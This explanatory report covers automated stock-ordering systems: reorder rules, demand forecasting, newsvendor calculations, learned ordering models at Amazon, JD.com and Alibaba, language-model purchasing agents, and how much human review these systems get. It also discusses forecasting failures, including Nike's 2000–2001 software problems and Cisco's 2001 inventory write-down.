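# Automated stock ordering without human review: how the systems work, how they fail, and who is responsible

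## What are automated ordering systems, and how much do they decide alone?

An automated ordering system is software that decides what stock a business should buy, how much of it and when. Retailers, distributors and manufacturers use such systems because they must order goods before they know how many customers will want them. Some systems only advise a human buyer, while others send purchase orders straight to the supplier. An unreviewed order is a purchase order that is sent without a person approving it, although people may well have approved the supplier, the budget and the software beforehand.

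For example, a small shop sells about ten bags of ground coffee a day, and its wholesaler needs four days to deliver, which is the lead time. The till subtracts every sale from the stock record, and each night a program compares the record with a threshold, which the owner has set at 55 bags. Four days of normal sales will use up 40 of them. The other 15 are safety stock in case customers buy more than usual or the truck comes late. On Monday evening the record falls to 55, and the program sends the wholesaler an order for 60 bags.

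By Tuesday evening the shelf holds only 45 bags, but the program should not order again because 60 more are on their way. It uses the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus what the shop owes customers. On Tuesday that is 105 bags, or 100 if a café has paid for five and not yet collected them. If the program counted only the bags on the shelf, it would reorder every night until the truck arrived.

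If sales stay normal, the shop has 15 bags left when the truck arrives on Friday evening. If a rival shop closes and customers start buying 15 bags a day, the coffee runs out during Friday and the shop has a stockout, so people who come for coffee leave without it. If sales instead drop to three bags a day, the 60 new bags join 43 old ones, and the shop has overstock, with more than a month's supply. Extra coffee ties up money and space, and the shop would have to throw most extra sandwiches away.

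Human buyers do not weigh ordering too much and ordering too little equally. The Japan Franchise Association's *「新たなコンビニのあり方検討会」報告書 進捗状況* (2025) collects progress reports that convenience chains wrote for Japan's economy ministry. In it, Poplar, a small chain, says some of its franchisees order too little for fear of waste, and then sell out. Its head office proposes larger orders to them and pays for any extra waste that results. An ordering system has to make the same trade-off for every item each time it orders.

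### Three kinds of system

The coffee program follows a fixed reorder rule. A person chooses the threshold and the quantity, and the software applies them until somebody changes them. Such rules are still in ordinary use. Yamazawa, a Japanese supermarket company with 70 stores, already ordered its groceries and household goods this way, topping each item up to a reference level (ヤマザワ, 2024). The rule did not work for eggs and chilled food, which have a short shelf life, so experienced staff judged demand by instinct and ordered those items by hand.

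More elaborate systems combine a forecast with an optimiser. A statistical or machine-learned model estimates how many units customers will want, using past sales and often the season or planned promotions. The optimiser is a program that turns this estimate into an order by searching for the best quantity given certain costs and limits. The limits can be physical. At Trial, a Japanese supermarket chain, software from Retail-CIX (2026) calculates how much will fit on the shelf and groups orders to reduce the number of deliveries.

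Amazon's automated ordering system is probably the best documented. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, a company history from about 2022, a single model forecasts seasonal demand, spikes around planned events, and demand for products with hardly any sales history. Amazon acknowledges that most of its systems treated demand for each item as independent of demand for others, although customers often buy a substitute when a product is unavailable.

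Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model acts over many steps, using tools such as email, a database or a purchasing interface. An agent told to keep coffee in stock might look up recent sales, read a wholesaler's message about a delay, ask a second supplier for a price and then fill in the order. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes a similar commercial product from Duvo.ai, a European company. The product reads suppliers' price proposals, estimates an acceptable range from commodity, labour and transport costs, and writes back to accept or reject each proposal.

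A reorder rule or a forecasting system typically returns a quantity for an item that someone has already listed. An agent may also choose the supplier, the wording of the message and what to do next, so it has more ways to go wrong. An agent can still take its quantities from a conventional forecasting model.

### Degrees of autonomy

A system's sophistication is a poor guide to how much it decides alone. A crude rule can send orders that nobody sees, while an expensive forecasting model may only suggest what to order.

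At the lowest level of autonomy, the system suggests orders, and a person must approve them before they go to the supplier. At the next level, the system places each order unless a person stops it first. At the highest level, the system places orders and people check the results later, by sampling orders or following up complaints. Many systems combine these levels. Under exception review, for instance, people review the orders that a rule has flagged, and the rest go out unreviewed.

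Practitioners often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and looser supervision "human on the loop". According to *AI Agents*, a topic page from the trade journal Supply Chain Management Review, most planning software still has a human in the loop, with planners running scheduled processes and staying involved in the result.

Amazon went through the whole range of automation in a few years. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, describes the change through former employees' accounts. Until 2012, Amazon's vendor managers decided how much of a product to buy, negotiated the price and placed the order. Then a machine-learning team began to build forecasts. Once these were good enough, Amazon added them to the vendor managers' software as advice.

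According to Amazon Science, Amazon ran randomised trials lasting several months before full automation. Algorithms managed some products, at first in media categories, while comparable products stayed with the traditional method. Staff could override the algorithms' decisions but did so only a small percentage of the time. By the same account, someone in a senior meeting around 2014 proposed making these categories "100% automated", and someone else predicted chaos. Amazon went ahead and extended the system across its retail business over the next few years.

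By 2015 the programme was called Hands off the Wheel. Senior management set targets for the share of staff actions that the software should take over. It also discouraged manual interventions, and TheWrap reports that some of them needed a category manager's approval. A buyer might therefore need permission to change an order that the software could place without anyone's approval.

All this happened well before language models could do office work, and several features of ordinary replenishment help explain why. One is volume. Ralf Herbrich, who led the machine-learning team, recalled that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, when Amazon had 20 million to cover. Deepak Bhatia, the vice president in charge of the supply-chain software, said that by 2011 the groups managing inventory had only an "illusion of control". Requiring someone to approve each order gives little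 protection if nobody can read them all.

The task also leaves good records. Before risking any money, Herbrich's team could test each new formula on the previous year's records and compare the results with what the human buyers had ordered. The decision is also narrow, because the item and supplier in a routine order are already known and the software only has to fill in a quantity and a date. If the quantity is somewhat too high, the next order can often be smaller. This correction works better for detergent than for strawberries, which may be why Yamazawa automated its groceries first.

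Auditing these decisions afterwards is hard, though. Hundreds of people at Amazon were answering questions from sellers and others about why they suddenly had more inventory or a different in-stock rate. Salal Humair, another of the unit's vice presidents, said one such question could take hundreds of person-hours to answer. Amazon was still working on ways to make the automated decisions explainable.

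### What companies run in 2025 and 2026

Amazon is the clearest case of unreviewed ordering on a large scale. In June 2022, its executives gave a talk about a "hands-off-the-wheel" system that decides "what products to buy, how much to buy, where to place them", according to Amazon Science's *re:MARS revisited*. Inside Retail's *Inside Amazon's algorithm for smarter inventory and demand planning* (2025) reports that the unit behind the system powers buying decisions worldwide, and Amazon says its forecasts cover more than 400 million products a day. However, the explicit claim that whole categories ran without human buyers is older and concerns the years around 2014.

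Amazon's automated ordering also covers only part of its store. About 60% of the store's sales went through a service for independent sellers when the company history was written, and those sellers decided how much stock to send in. Kantrowitz's interviews independently support the claim that buyers lost control of ordering, but the claim that the change raised in-stock rates and cut costs comes from Amazon's account of its own trials.

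Walmart claims less automation than its reputation suggests. Walmart (2025) described software called Self-Healing Inventory, which detects too much stock in one place and automatically reroutes it to stores that need it. This moves goods Walmart already has rather than buying more from a supplier. The agent tools in the same statement answer employees' questions, such as which items arrived short, and recommend what to do next. A few weeks earlier, Walmart (2025) had written that it was still evaluating which actions agents should carry out alone and "where human oversight and approval remain essential". Elsewhere Walmart says agentic systems anticipate demand and decide where inventory sits, but again does not say who approves purchases.

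*Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, states that Walmart "now uses agentic AI for autonomous inventory replenishment" but cites no source. This is poor evidence that language-model agents are placing the orders, and it goes further than Walmart's own statements cited here, which do not show that any orders go out without human review. Walmart may well send routine orders that no person reads, since a retailer of its size has good reason to.

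Japanese convenience chains, by contrast, describe their AI-assisted ordering as advice, although it now reaches most of their shops. The table shows what each chain told the ministry in autumn 2025, as compiled by the Japan Franchise Association.

| Chain | What the system does, in the chain's terms | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawson | Recommends the product range, orders and markdowns | All stores since July 2024 |
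| FamilyMart | Proposes the best order quantity and recommends products that sell well in model stores | All stores |
| Seven-Eleven | Proposes suitable stock and shortens ordering time | In testing, as the chain installs its new store system |
| Seicomart | "Order support system" to reduce ordering work and stockouts | 99% of stores |
| Daily Yamazaki | Recommends order quantities from past sales | Final tests in company-run stores |

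Seven-Eleven's AI ordering system is a new version of one it already had. *老舗コンビニエンス ストアの変革* (篠沢, 2025), a conference presentation by managers of the chain's systems project, shows AI ordering spreading from products that do not need daily delivery to longer-lasting fresh ones. Jiji Press's *TOKYO REPORT* (2025) calls Seven-Eleven's system an "advisory tool" and says that Lawson's recommends quantities.

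"Propose" and "recommend" imply that someone in the shop still places the order. None of the chains says who does this, or whether a proposal becomes an order automatically if nobody acts on it, which would make the system one degree more automated. The chains may only give advice because franchisees bear at least part of the cost of unsold food. A head office that ordered for them might end up paying for the waste, as Poplar already offers to do.

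The chains' results are not an independent test either. Lawson was the only one of the three largest chains to gain customers in the first half of its 2026 financial year, with a 0.5% rise. 食品新聞's *コンビニ3社 売上堅調も客数に明暗 販促強化、収益力向上へ 中間期業績* (2026), a report in a Japanese food-trade newspaper, lists better ordering among the causes, and Lawson's president partly credited the AI-improved product range. But Lawson was selling enlarged portions at unchanged prices over the same months, and nobody can use these figures to separate the two effects.

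Product names are a poor guide to how much a system decides alone, because a system called "automatic" may still rely on a person to place the order. Trial had what its supplier calls automatic ordering in 264 stores by February 2026. Yamazawa's newer system for chilled food is also called automated ordering, but a member of staff checks the products the AI picks before the order goes out.

Language-model agents are much less established than the older systems. *Scaling Agentic AI*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, reports a survey in which just 4% of respondents said they were operating AI at scale in procurement and sourcing, although nearly 90% had pilots or plans. Because the larger figure includes plans, it is better evidence of interest than of use. The smaller figure doesn't prove that the pilots failed, since some were probably still new. Still, by February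 2026 Supply Chain Management Review had published an article on how to reset supply-chain automation "after AI agent pilots underperformed".

Retailers are still interested in AI. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, ‘smart’ shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that executives at Gap, Dollar General, Ulta Beauty and Kohl's promoted their AI plans to investors in late summer 2026. Those plans include chatbots and predictive models as well as agents, so they are weak evidence that agents are buying stock.

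The companies that sell agents often describe them more cautiously than their customers do in announcements. Jason Busch of Gain, whose agents negotiate with suppliers by email, told Modern Retail that a human should keep checking the system even after the client trusts it, though how often they check may change. Tomas Cupr, chief executive of Duvo.ai, said, "You cannot expect this to be fully autonomous." His company hands the conversation back to the retailer when a supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers.

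## How does the software turn data into a purchase order?

The owner of the coffee shop decided in advance to reorder when stock fell to 55 bags, and to buy 60. A forecasting system recalculates figures like these for every product, often every few days. It collects records, forecasts demand, weighs the cost of running out against the cost of overstock, calculates a quantity and adjusts it to what the supplier will sell.

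### Collecting the records

The system starts with past sales, the stock on hand and on order, and each supplier's prices and delivery times. Large retailers use much more data. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amazon model that also uses the product's brand, words from its description, how close the date is to public holidays, and how often customers viewed its web page. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba that uses 190 inputs per product. An error in the stock record affects every later step.

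Accurate sales records can still understate demand. If a shop has 12 units and sells them all by noon, it records sales of 12, however many customers come for one in the afternoon. The unrecorded demand is called censored demand. A system that treats sales as demand will forecast too low and order too little, and the shop will sell out again.

Amazon's correction uses page views, because people keep looking at a product after it has sold out. Suppose that in one week a product's page gets 300 views while the product is in stock, leading to 15 sales, and 200 views while it is out of stock. At the same 5% conversion rate, those 200 views represent about 10 missed sales, so the system estimates demand at 25 instead of 15. This works only if people who view the page of an unavailable product are as likely to buy as other visitors. They may not be, for instance if one customer checks the page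 every morning.

Alibaba's system extrapolates demand from the time an item sells out. A physical shop has no page views, but it could do the same because it can usually tell when it sold the last unit.

### Forecasting a range of demand

The forecast has to cover the protection period, which is the lead time plus the interval between orders. Suppose the supplier takes four days to deliver and the system orders every three days. An order placed today arrives on day four. The system places its next order on day three, and those goods arrive on day seven, so today's forecast has to cover seven days of demand.

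The software needs more than an average forecast to choose an order quantity, because demand may turn out well above or below the average, and ordering too much costs a different amount from ordering too little. Forecasting models therefore often produce quantiles. A 90% quantile is the level that demand should stay below nine times out of ten. One of the conventional methods that Madeka and colleagues tested takes the 50% and 90% quantiles from a neural network and fits a curve through them to estimate the rest of the range of possible demand.

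A simpler description uses a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how far demand typically is from the mean. Suppose a product sells an average of 20 units a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and one day's sales don't help predict the next day's. Over seven days, the mean is 7 × 20 = 140 units. The standard deviation is 6 × √7, or about 15.9 units, rather than 7 × 6 = 42, because high and low days partly cancel out.

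### Choosing a service target

Suppose a missing unit costs the retailer 3, mostly in lost profit, and an excess unit costs 1 in storage and tied-up money. To find the right stock for the seven days, consider adding units one at a time. Each extra unit saves 3 if somebody wants it and wastes 1 if nobody does. The retailer should keep adding units as long as:

3 × (chance that somebody wants the unit) > 1 × (chance that nobody does)

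The chance that somebody wants the next unit falls as the stock grows. The two sides become equal when there is a 75% chance that the unit will be left over, because 3 × 0.25 = 1 × 0.75. The same reasoning works for any pair of costs. The best stock is the level that demand will stay within with a probability equal to the critical ratio:

critical ratio = shortage cost / (shortage cost + excess cost)

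This is the newsvendor problem, named after a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy and cannot sell the leftovers the next day.

A ratio of 0.75 means that the stock runs out before the next delivery in about one period out of four, not that a quarter of customers are unable to buy the product. In this example, the shortfall at the end of a period averages only two or three units.

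The costs are hard to determine. In a field test at JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, Qi, Shi and colleagues used a shortage cost of 88 and an excess cost of 12, a ratio of 0.88 (*A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*). Alibaba does not use these costs because, as Xie and colleagues point out, nobody can directly observe the demand that a stockout leaves unmet. It scores its system on the share of days that end in a stockout and on how long the average unit stays in stock. In one test, a one-point cut in the stockout rate counted as much as holding roughly two days' less stock. Somebody still has to choose how to weigh the two measures, and that choice affects every order, including those that nobody reviews.

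### Calculating the order

The target now has to become a number of units. If demand follows a bell curve, the order-up-to level is:

order-up-to level = mean demand over the protection period + z × its standard deviation

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the mean that the level must be to meet the target. For a ratio of 0.75, z is about 0.67. The level is therefore 140 + 0.67 × 15.9, or about 151 units, of which 11 are safety stock. The system orders 51 units if the inventory position is 100, and none if it is 151 or more.

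The shortage cost matters a good deal. The table keeps the excess cost at 1 and the inventory position at 100.

| Shortage cost | Critical ratio | z | Order-up-to level | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 140 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 151 | 51 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 160 | 60 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 1.64 | 166 | 66 |

The figure of 151 is approximate. It assumes that each day's sales are independent, which is rarely true, since a heatwave can lift sales all week. If all seven days rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 42 and the level about 168. The calculation also assumes a fixed lead time, but suppliers are sometimes late. The version in Qi and colleagues' paper accounts for variation in delivery times. If the lead time here had a standard deviation of one day, the level would rise to about 157.

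The bell curve suits products that sell steadily. It fits poorly when a product usually sells one unit a week and occasionally ten, so JD.com's researchers also tested a lopsided curve that never goes below zero. The example also treats the mean and standard deviation as known, but the system has to estimate them from past sales that may be out of date.

The formula also assumes that customers will wait for an out-of-stock product, but most will not. Madeka and colleagues cite surveys in which only 15% to 23% of customers would delay a purchase when the item was out of stock. The rest buy something else or shop elsewhere, and the next delivery does not recover those sales. When sales can be lost this way, ordering up to a fixed level is no longer guaranteed to be the cheapest rule, although it may still be a good one.

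### Rounding and sending the order

Suppliers often sell by the case. If a case holds 12 units, the system cannot order 51, so it must order either 48 or 60. With the costs above, the expected cost of shortages and leftovers is about 20.5 for 48 units and 23.1 for 60, so the system should round down, though it should round up if the shortage cost is 9. A program that always rounds up will steadily overstock products whose cases are large compared with their sales.

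Minimum orders can distort the quantity more. Suppose the supplier requires an order of at least 100 units. If the system waits, the shop will almost certainly run out before the next order can arrive. If it buys 100, the inventory position rises to 200, or ten days' sales. That is fine for detergent, but some sandwiches would spoil before they sold. Products may also share limited warehouse space or a limited stock budget, so a larger order for one leaves less for another.

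The software then fills in a purchase order with the item, quantity, price, delivery address and date. Large companies commonly send purchase orders through electronic data interchange, a set of standard formats that lets one firm's computers pass business documents to another's. The order may go through without anyone at either company seeing it.

Finally, the system adds the ordered units to its stock on order. It needs a reply from the supplier to keep this figure accurate. If the supplier can deliver only 30 of 48 units and the system receives no notice of the shortfall, the inventory position will include 18 units that are not coming, and the next order will be too small.

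### Systems that learn the order directly

Researchers call the two-step method above "predict, then optimise". With this method, the most accurate forecast does not always produce the cheapest order, and errors in forecasting demand and delivery times can compound in the calculation. An end-to-end system instead uses a neural network trained to turn the records into an order quantity and evaluated by the resulting costs.

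Amazon's version used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network makes a series of decisions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. Letting an untrained network spend real money would be expensive, so Madeka and colleagues turned past records into a simulator. They reasoned that an order for a product does not change how many people want it, what rivals charge or how long the supplier takes, so the simulator could replay the same history with different orders.

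In each simulated week, the network chooses how much of a product to order. The simulator adds any goods that arrive, subtracts the week's demand, and records the revenue from sales minus the cost of purchases. Because every step is ordinary arithmetic, the training program can calculate how a small change to each of the network's internal settings would have changed the total across all the weeks. It adjusts the settings to increase that total and repeats the process over many products.

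The team trained the network on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on 19 later weeks. They set 100 as the score of a hypothetical buyer who knew future demand, prices and delivery times. When every method started with the stock that a newsvendor rule would have left, that rule scored about 65 and the learned system scored 79. A newsvendor rule rescaled to correct how the ordinary one handles lead times scored 74, so most of the improvement was possible without a learned policy.

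Amazon then ran a randomised trial on 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The learned system held 12% less inventory than the existing one, give or take 6 percentage points, with no statistically detectable change in revenue. Random assignment makes this strong evidence by the standards of the field. But the control group used the ordinary newsvendor rule, so the trial did not measure how much of the 12% reduction the rescaled rule would have achieved.

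JD.com's model instead learned from past orders that had been corrected in hindsight. Qi and colleagues knew what customers had gone on to buy and when the goods had arrived, so they could calculate what the best order would have been each time. They showed that the best order covers demand up to a certain point between its own arrival and the next delivery, and that the critical ratio determines this point. With costs of 3 and 1, the stock should last about three-quarters of the way to the next delivery. The network then learned to reproduce these best orders using only the information available when each order was placed.

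In a test on past data for 24,333 food products, the network's orders cost 23% more than orders placed with perfect hindsight would have. The excess was 36% and 38% for two methods that used the same kinds of neural network but kept forecasting and ordering separate, and 48% for the bell-curve formula with inputs estimated from the previous 180 days. The network also forecast demand and delivery time for each order so that staff could investigate strange quantities.

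The live test ran for 30 days in spring 2020 and covered 6,097 combinations of product and warehouse. Compared with a control group, holding costs were 26% lower, stockout costs 52% lower and the total 40% lower. These results are less reliable than Amazon's smaller figure. JD.com's marketing and retail teams volunteered the products for the test, and the researchers compared them with products that had similar demand and delivery times. The two groups may still have differed in other ways. One month in spring 2020 is also a poor guide to ordinary trading.

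### What has followed in 2025 and 2026

Both companies' early systems gave the network a lot of freedom. Madeka and colleagues designed theirs to output an order quantity rather than a target stock level, because order-up-to rules are not optimal when sales are lost and deliveries vary. Newer work has restored some of the old rules.

One reason is that training takes a lot of effort. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), earlier deep reinforcement learning could match good conventional rules on some standard inventory problems only after extensive tuning, and specialised methods often beat it. To make this easier, Alibaba had the network choose the order-up-to level and calculated the order quantity from it by subtraction. The system also ties the level to past and forecast sales, so a product selling 10,000 units a week gets a higher level than one selling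 ten.

In a test on Alibaba's past data, the same training method performed worse without these two constraints. After ten rounds of tuning, each lasting about a day, its stockout rate was ten percentage points higher and it kept stock about six days longer. By October 2025, the constrained system managed every product that Alibaba itself sells on Tmall, its online marketplace for brands, which came to over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

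Its benefits in use are harder to measure. In a 2024 pilot, the average time in stock fell by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, some of which would probably have improved anyway. The main rollout in April 2025 gives a more believable estimate, because Xie and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of what the old system would have ordered. Stock turned over one day faster for international products and two days faster for domestic ones, while stockouts stayed about the same.

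Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon (2025) found in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* that systems trained on data often learn known ordering principles without being programmed with them, such as buying less when more stock is already on the way. Building these principles in can make a system easier to interpret and more reliable on data it was not trained on. *Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion for goods that spoil.

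JD.com has also made its models easier to inspect. *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) describes a model that sets safety stock and target inventory directly from its sales forecasts. If the target looks wrong, staff can check whether a bad forecast caused it.

A newer JD.com system first learns from orders that a conventional optimisation model recommends, then improves on them through reinforcement learning. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2025 test on 331 snack products. These products were held in stock for 5.3 fewer days than a matched control group, with holding costs 30% lower and an in-stock rate 2.3% higher. Adjusting for both groups' performance a year earlier reduced the gain in the in-stock rate to 0.5% but still left a clear saving in holding costs.

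In the simulations, the system JD.com was already using produced a total cost of 3,491, compared with 3,153 for the new one. The bell-curve formula also beat the existing system, at 3,382, and the lopsided curve did better still, at 3,248. Beating a company's existing software is therefore weaker evidence for a learned system than it sounds, since a well-run textbook formula might beat it too.

The new system also ordered too cautiously before a major promotion, because most of its training data came from ordinary weeks. Zhao and colleagues corrected this by training it further on a small set of human experts' decisions.

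None of this shows that the orders went out unreviewed. JD.com tracks an "automation rate", the share of decisions that its models produce and the company carries out. Managers chose products with a high rate for the 2025 trial.

### What a language-model agent changes

The systems above need their inputs in a fixed form. If a supplier writes that a factory fire will delay deliveries, a person has to turn the message into a new lead time. A language-model agent can do that itself or look for another supplier.

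*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending business with 20 machines and gives it 18 tools. The agent can look up sales, stock and the weather, run its own database queries, set prices, buy products, send staff to refill the machines, and record plans and observations in a notebook. Orders take three days to reach the warehouse. The agent's instructions include the costs and constraints but no ordering rule, so it has to work out how to forecast demand and choose quantities.

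This flexibility can leave the business without a stable ordering rule. The formula above gives 51 every time it is run on the same inputs, and anybody can repeat the calculation. A trained network is harder to explain, but if it has no random element, it also gives the same answer for the same inputs until the company retrains it. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* that a language-model agent can produce different orders on different runs in the same situation.

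A company can keep much of that stability by having the agent handle the messages while a conventional program chooses the quantity. Suppose the supplier in the example emails to say that deliveries will take six days instead of four. The agent changes the lead time, the protection period becomes nine days, and the formula raises the order-up-to level to about 192. With 100 units in the inventory position, the order is 92 units. If the agent misreads six days as six weeks, the same formula gives an order of 827 units.

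## What happens when the system misjudges demand?

An ordering system can have the right lead time, an accurate stock record and a sound formula, and still buy the wrong quantity because customers want more or less than it forecast. Small forecast errors happen every week, and businesses hold safety stock to absorb them. Large errors tend to have recognisable causes.

### Why forecasts go wrong

Forecasting models rely on past sales, so they do badly when conditions change. Two years of sales data cover only two Christmases and quite possibly no recession. If people stop commuting, a coffee kiosk at a station will sell far less than the model predicts. The kiosk's safety stock will also be wrong, because the system calculated it from weeks when people still took the train.

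Even when conditions are normal, a jump in sales is hard to interpret, because on the first day a one-off purchase and a lasting rise in demand look the same in the sales records. Suppose a shop sells 20 units a day and forecasts by averaging its old forecast with the latest day's sales. One day a café buys 80 extra units for a festival, so the shop sells 100. The forecast jumps to 60, and after four more days of 20 sales it is still 22.5. Giving the latest day a weight of only 10% would limit the jump to 28, but if demand doubled to 40 and stayed there, the forecast would take a week to get halfway there.

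Sometimes the system lacks the information that would explain a change in sales. If nobody records that a product was at half price, the software will treat the extra sales as growth and keep ordering more after the price goes back up. Customers may then buy less than usual because they stocked up during the promotion. Even when the promotion is recorded, the system can still order the wrong amount. JD.com found that its newer system ordered too cautiously before a promotion.

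Substitutes cause a similar problem. Say two brands of pasta each sell 20 packs a day. One runs out for a day, and half its customers buy the other brand. Recorded sales are 0 and 30, so the averaging rule forecasts 10 and 25 for the next day, although demand for each brand is still 20.

### When a stockout hides demand

The missing brand of pasta is an example of censored demand, which can keep a forecast too low indefinitely. Suppose a greengrocer's customers want exactly 20 kilograms of tomatoes a day. The shop uses the same averaging rule and tops up its stock each morning. One day the supplier delivers too little, so the shop has only 15 kilograms to sell. The new forecast is the average of 20 and 15, or 17.5.

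What happens next depends on the safety stock. The table compares a shop that stocks exactly its forecast with one that adds 2 kilograms.

| Day | Stock, no safety stock | Sales | New forecast | Stock, 2 kg extra | Sales | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (short delivery) | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 20 | 19.25 |
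| 4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 21.25 | 20 | 19.63 |

Without safety stock, the shop sells out every day and never stops turning away an eighth of its demand. A manager who checks forecasts against sales will find nothing wrong, because the forecast is 17.5 kilograms and the shop sells exactly that. The shop with safety stock recovers because the extra stock lets it sell more than it forecast. Its forecast rises by half the safety stock each day until it has enough tomatoes to meet demand, and then the remaining gap between forecast and demand halves each day.

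Real demand varies, which makes the problem worse for a shop with no safety stock. It can never sell more than its forecast, so a quiet day lowers the forecast but a busy day cannot raise it. If rain cuts demand to 10.5 kilograms, the forecast drops from 17.5 to 14 kilograms and stays there after demand recovers. The shop can correct the forecast by estimating how much more it would have sold if it had not run out, as Amazon does with page views, or by stocking more for a few days.

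### Long lead times and slow discovery

The same forecasting error costs much more when goods take a long time to arrive. Suppose a system raises its forecast from 20 units a day to 30 after a spike, while true demand stays at 20. If the protection period is seven days, the order-up-to level rises by 70 units, which the shop can sell in three and a half days. If the goods come by sea and the protection period is 100 days, the level rises by 1,000 units, or 50 days' sales. The retailer may also be unable to cancel an order for goods that a factory has already made. An underestimate is just as hard to correct, since the missing units take a full lead time to arrive.

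People usually notice a stockout sooner than an overstock. An empty shelf is visible the same day and customers complain about it, but a full shelf looks like good service, and weeks of slow sales may pass before anyone decides there is too much stock. The excess can take even longer to appear in the accounts as a write-down, the loss a company records when its stock is worth less than it cost. The greengrocer's small daily shortage is an exception, because the shop may see selling out by evening as a success.

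This difference can push managers towards buying too much. They hear about shortages at once, and the cost of fixing them arrives later.

### Nike, 2000 to 2001

Nike's trouble with planning software from i2 Technologies is a standard example of a computer ordering the wrong goods. Nike made 5 million pairs of spring shoes for which it had no orders, while popular models such as the Air Force One ran short, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste*. In February 2001, Nike said the problems had cut its quarterly shoe sales by $80 million to $100 million, according to the same newspaper's *I2 Shares Plunge After Complaint on Product* (2001). Nike's shares fell 19% and i2's fell 22%.

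Much of this seems to have happened because orders were tracked badly, rather than because demand was predicted badly. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a later account that draws on shareholders' court documents, describes software that ignored some orders and duplicated others. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit* reports that Nike's staff also entered some orders in both the old and new systems. Retailers ordered 90% of their Nike shoes six months ahead, so Nike already knew most of the demand it had to meet.

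Nike still needed forecasts because shoes took about nine months to make, and it had to start some of them before retailers' orders came in. In spring 2001 it moved short- and medium-range shoe planning from i2's demand planner to a system that relied more on actual orders. Nike kept the i2 software for clothing, which suggests that the company still saw some use for it.

Nike's unsold shoes resulted from human decisions as well as a software fault. Managers connected i2's software to Nike's old computer systems instead of waiting for the new ones, and about 200 planners used it with too little training. i2 blamed Nike's customisation. The demand-planning software also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so the planners could not easily check what they had asked factories to make, and their involvement was little help.

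The famous $400 million figure is misleading because it was the planned cost of a much larger overhaul. Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, cited it when he complained about what he had got for the money. Nike put i2's share at $10 million, though CIO notes that some observers thought it was higher.

### Cisco, 2001

Cisco, which makes networking equipment, recorded a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory in spring 2001. The usual explanation, given in SupplyChainBrain's *Risky Business at Cisco Systems*, is that Cisco relied too heavily on forecasting software that could not adjust to actual demand. There is some truth in this. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, told analysts, "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001).

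Managers' decisions play a larger part in the company's filings. In its annual report, Cisco (2001) wrote that it based purchases on demand forecasts, but had also built up stocks of parts with long lead times and committed to buying more because those parts had been scarce. In Cisco's April announcement (2001), its finance chief, Larry Carter, said the company kept adding inventory and capacity because demand had beaten expectations for most of 2000. Revenue then fell by about 30% in a single quarter.

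The forecasts may have started from an inflated order book. By October 2000, Cisco had $3.8 billion in unfilled customer orders, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. Some customers, tired of waiting, had ordered the same equipment from more than one distributor. If a customer needs 100 routers and orders 100 from each of two distributors, the order book shows demand for 200 until one order arrives and the customer cancels the other.

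Ian Bell, a former middle manager, described this double ordering to the Los Angeles Times. He had left Cisco in 1999, so his account is weak evidence of what happened at the peak. But MHL News gives a similar account and cites an academic at Stanford's business school who thought Cisco's losses would have been much smaller if its managers had recognised the duplicates. A program using the same order book would also have had to identify the duplicates. An engineer who left Cisco in November 2000 said the company had ignored its own practice of keeping little stock.

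The forecasts were too high, and managers who had been short of parts for a year chose to buy even more than the forecasts required. None of these accounts shows software buying the parts without approval.

Cisco also shows how late an overstock can come to light. The company had known about the shortages for months, but it did not take the $2.25 billion charge until the quarter after 27 January 2001. In the six months to that date, it had set aside $338 million for inventory losses (Cisco, 2001).

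### Early 2020 and the tariffs of 2025

In March 2020, shoppers in many countries emptied shelves of toilet paper, flour and hand sanitiser, while closed restaurants and offices stopped buying almost everything. Ordering systems had no comparable weeks in their sales history. Demand spikes, substitution and stockouts also happened at once.

Stockpiling is especially hard for a system that forecasts from recent sales to handle. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of toilet paper a week. One week every customer buys a month's supply, so the shop sells 400 packs that week and none for the next three. The averaging rule forecasts 250 packs after the rush, then 125, then 63, then 31 for the week when demand returns to 100. The shop orders too much while customers are using up their packs at home and too little when they come back. In practice the shop would probably run out during the rush,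 so its sales records would also understate the peak in demand.

It is hard to say how much ordering software added to the shortages of 2020, since human buyers had not foreseen the lockdowns either. People also misjudged what would follow. The property website Zillow expected a stagnant housing market and halved what it charged estate agents for leads, according to Fortune (2022), but a historic boom began in the summer of 2020.

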